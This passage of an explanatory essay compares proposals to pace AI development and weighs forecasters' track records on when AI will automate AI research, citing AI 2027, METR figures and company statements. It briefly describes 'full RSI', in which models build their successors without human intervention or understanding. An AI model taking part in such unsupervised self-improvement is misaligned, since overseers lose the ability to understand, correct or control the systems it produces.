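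OpenAI's chief scientist prefers limits based on pre-training loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which companies pause training models to a lower loss for at least a few months. They think this would help less than other measures, partly because companies could find ways to make a model more capable without lowering its pre-training loss.

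All the figures in the table come from members of the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, which was very wrong about the speedup in November. The figures are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting a date. A two-month wait could move a forecast from November 2027 to January 2028, past the literal deadline, but would make almost no difference to whether AI can do the research by the end of 2028. Only a measure that causes a delay of about a year, like the compute cap, would matter much for the end-of-2028 deadline.

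The waiting period could affect whether a company lets AI run the research more than when AI becomes capable of it. Amodei separates ordinary uses of AI in research from "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to do it. If companies follow that advice, forecasts that AI will be able to build its successor might prove correct even if no AI ever does so. Competition makes this hard to count on, since a company that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

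### The forecasters' records and incentives

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed record, because it made many specific predictions in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the authors, suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". A later date, such as 2028, would therefore not mean that the group's 2025 forecast had failed.

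Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Progress varied widely between measures. According to Second Thoughts, the group itself estimated that uplift had reached only 17% of the prediction at that point, and benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. The leading companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. By November, the group's estimate of AI's effect on research was ahead of the scenario.

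Kokotajlo's median dates show how unstable such forecasts are, though the events differ somewhat:

| When he made the forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
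| November 2026 | AI research fully automated | Late 2027 |

The spring figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In little more than two years, the group has moved its dates later and then earlier again, by a year or more each time. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the group publishes its reasons each time. But another surprising report could easily lead it to move the dates later again.

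Ajeya Cotra's forecasts suggest that a cautious trend can also mislead. METR's November figure of about 40 hours was near the top of the range she had forecast in January for the end of the year. By the spring, Clark reports, she thought about 100 hours was a reasonable expectation, which now looks too high. Sceptics' forecasts have also had mixed results. The 2025 blog post predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027, a prediction that is already hard to reconcile with METR's findings about Anthropic. Its prediction that AI won't have fully automated AI research could still prove right.

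Incentives don't explain the disagreement well. Clark's company gains if investors believe that AI will soon build itself, but that belief may also attract regulation, and he calls his conclusion reluctant. Erdil also works for a leading developer, and his forecast timeline is among the longest. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter from July 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. This request is hard to explain if they were only promoting their employers.

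A company's share price doesn't necessarily fall when it acts cautiously, either. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the waiting period and the training delay. One day's price is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the measures would cost little.

People outside the companies have reasons to exaggerate too. The AI Futures Project wants governments to pause AI development, and an early date makes a pause seem more urgent. Insiders' access to unreleased models probably matters more than either side's motives, because it gives them evidence that outsiders can't check.
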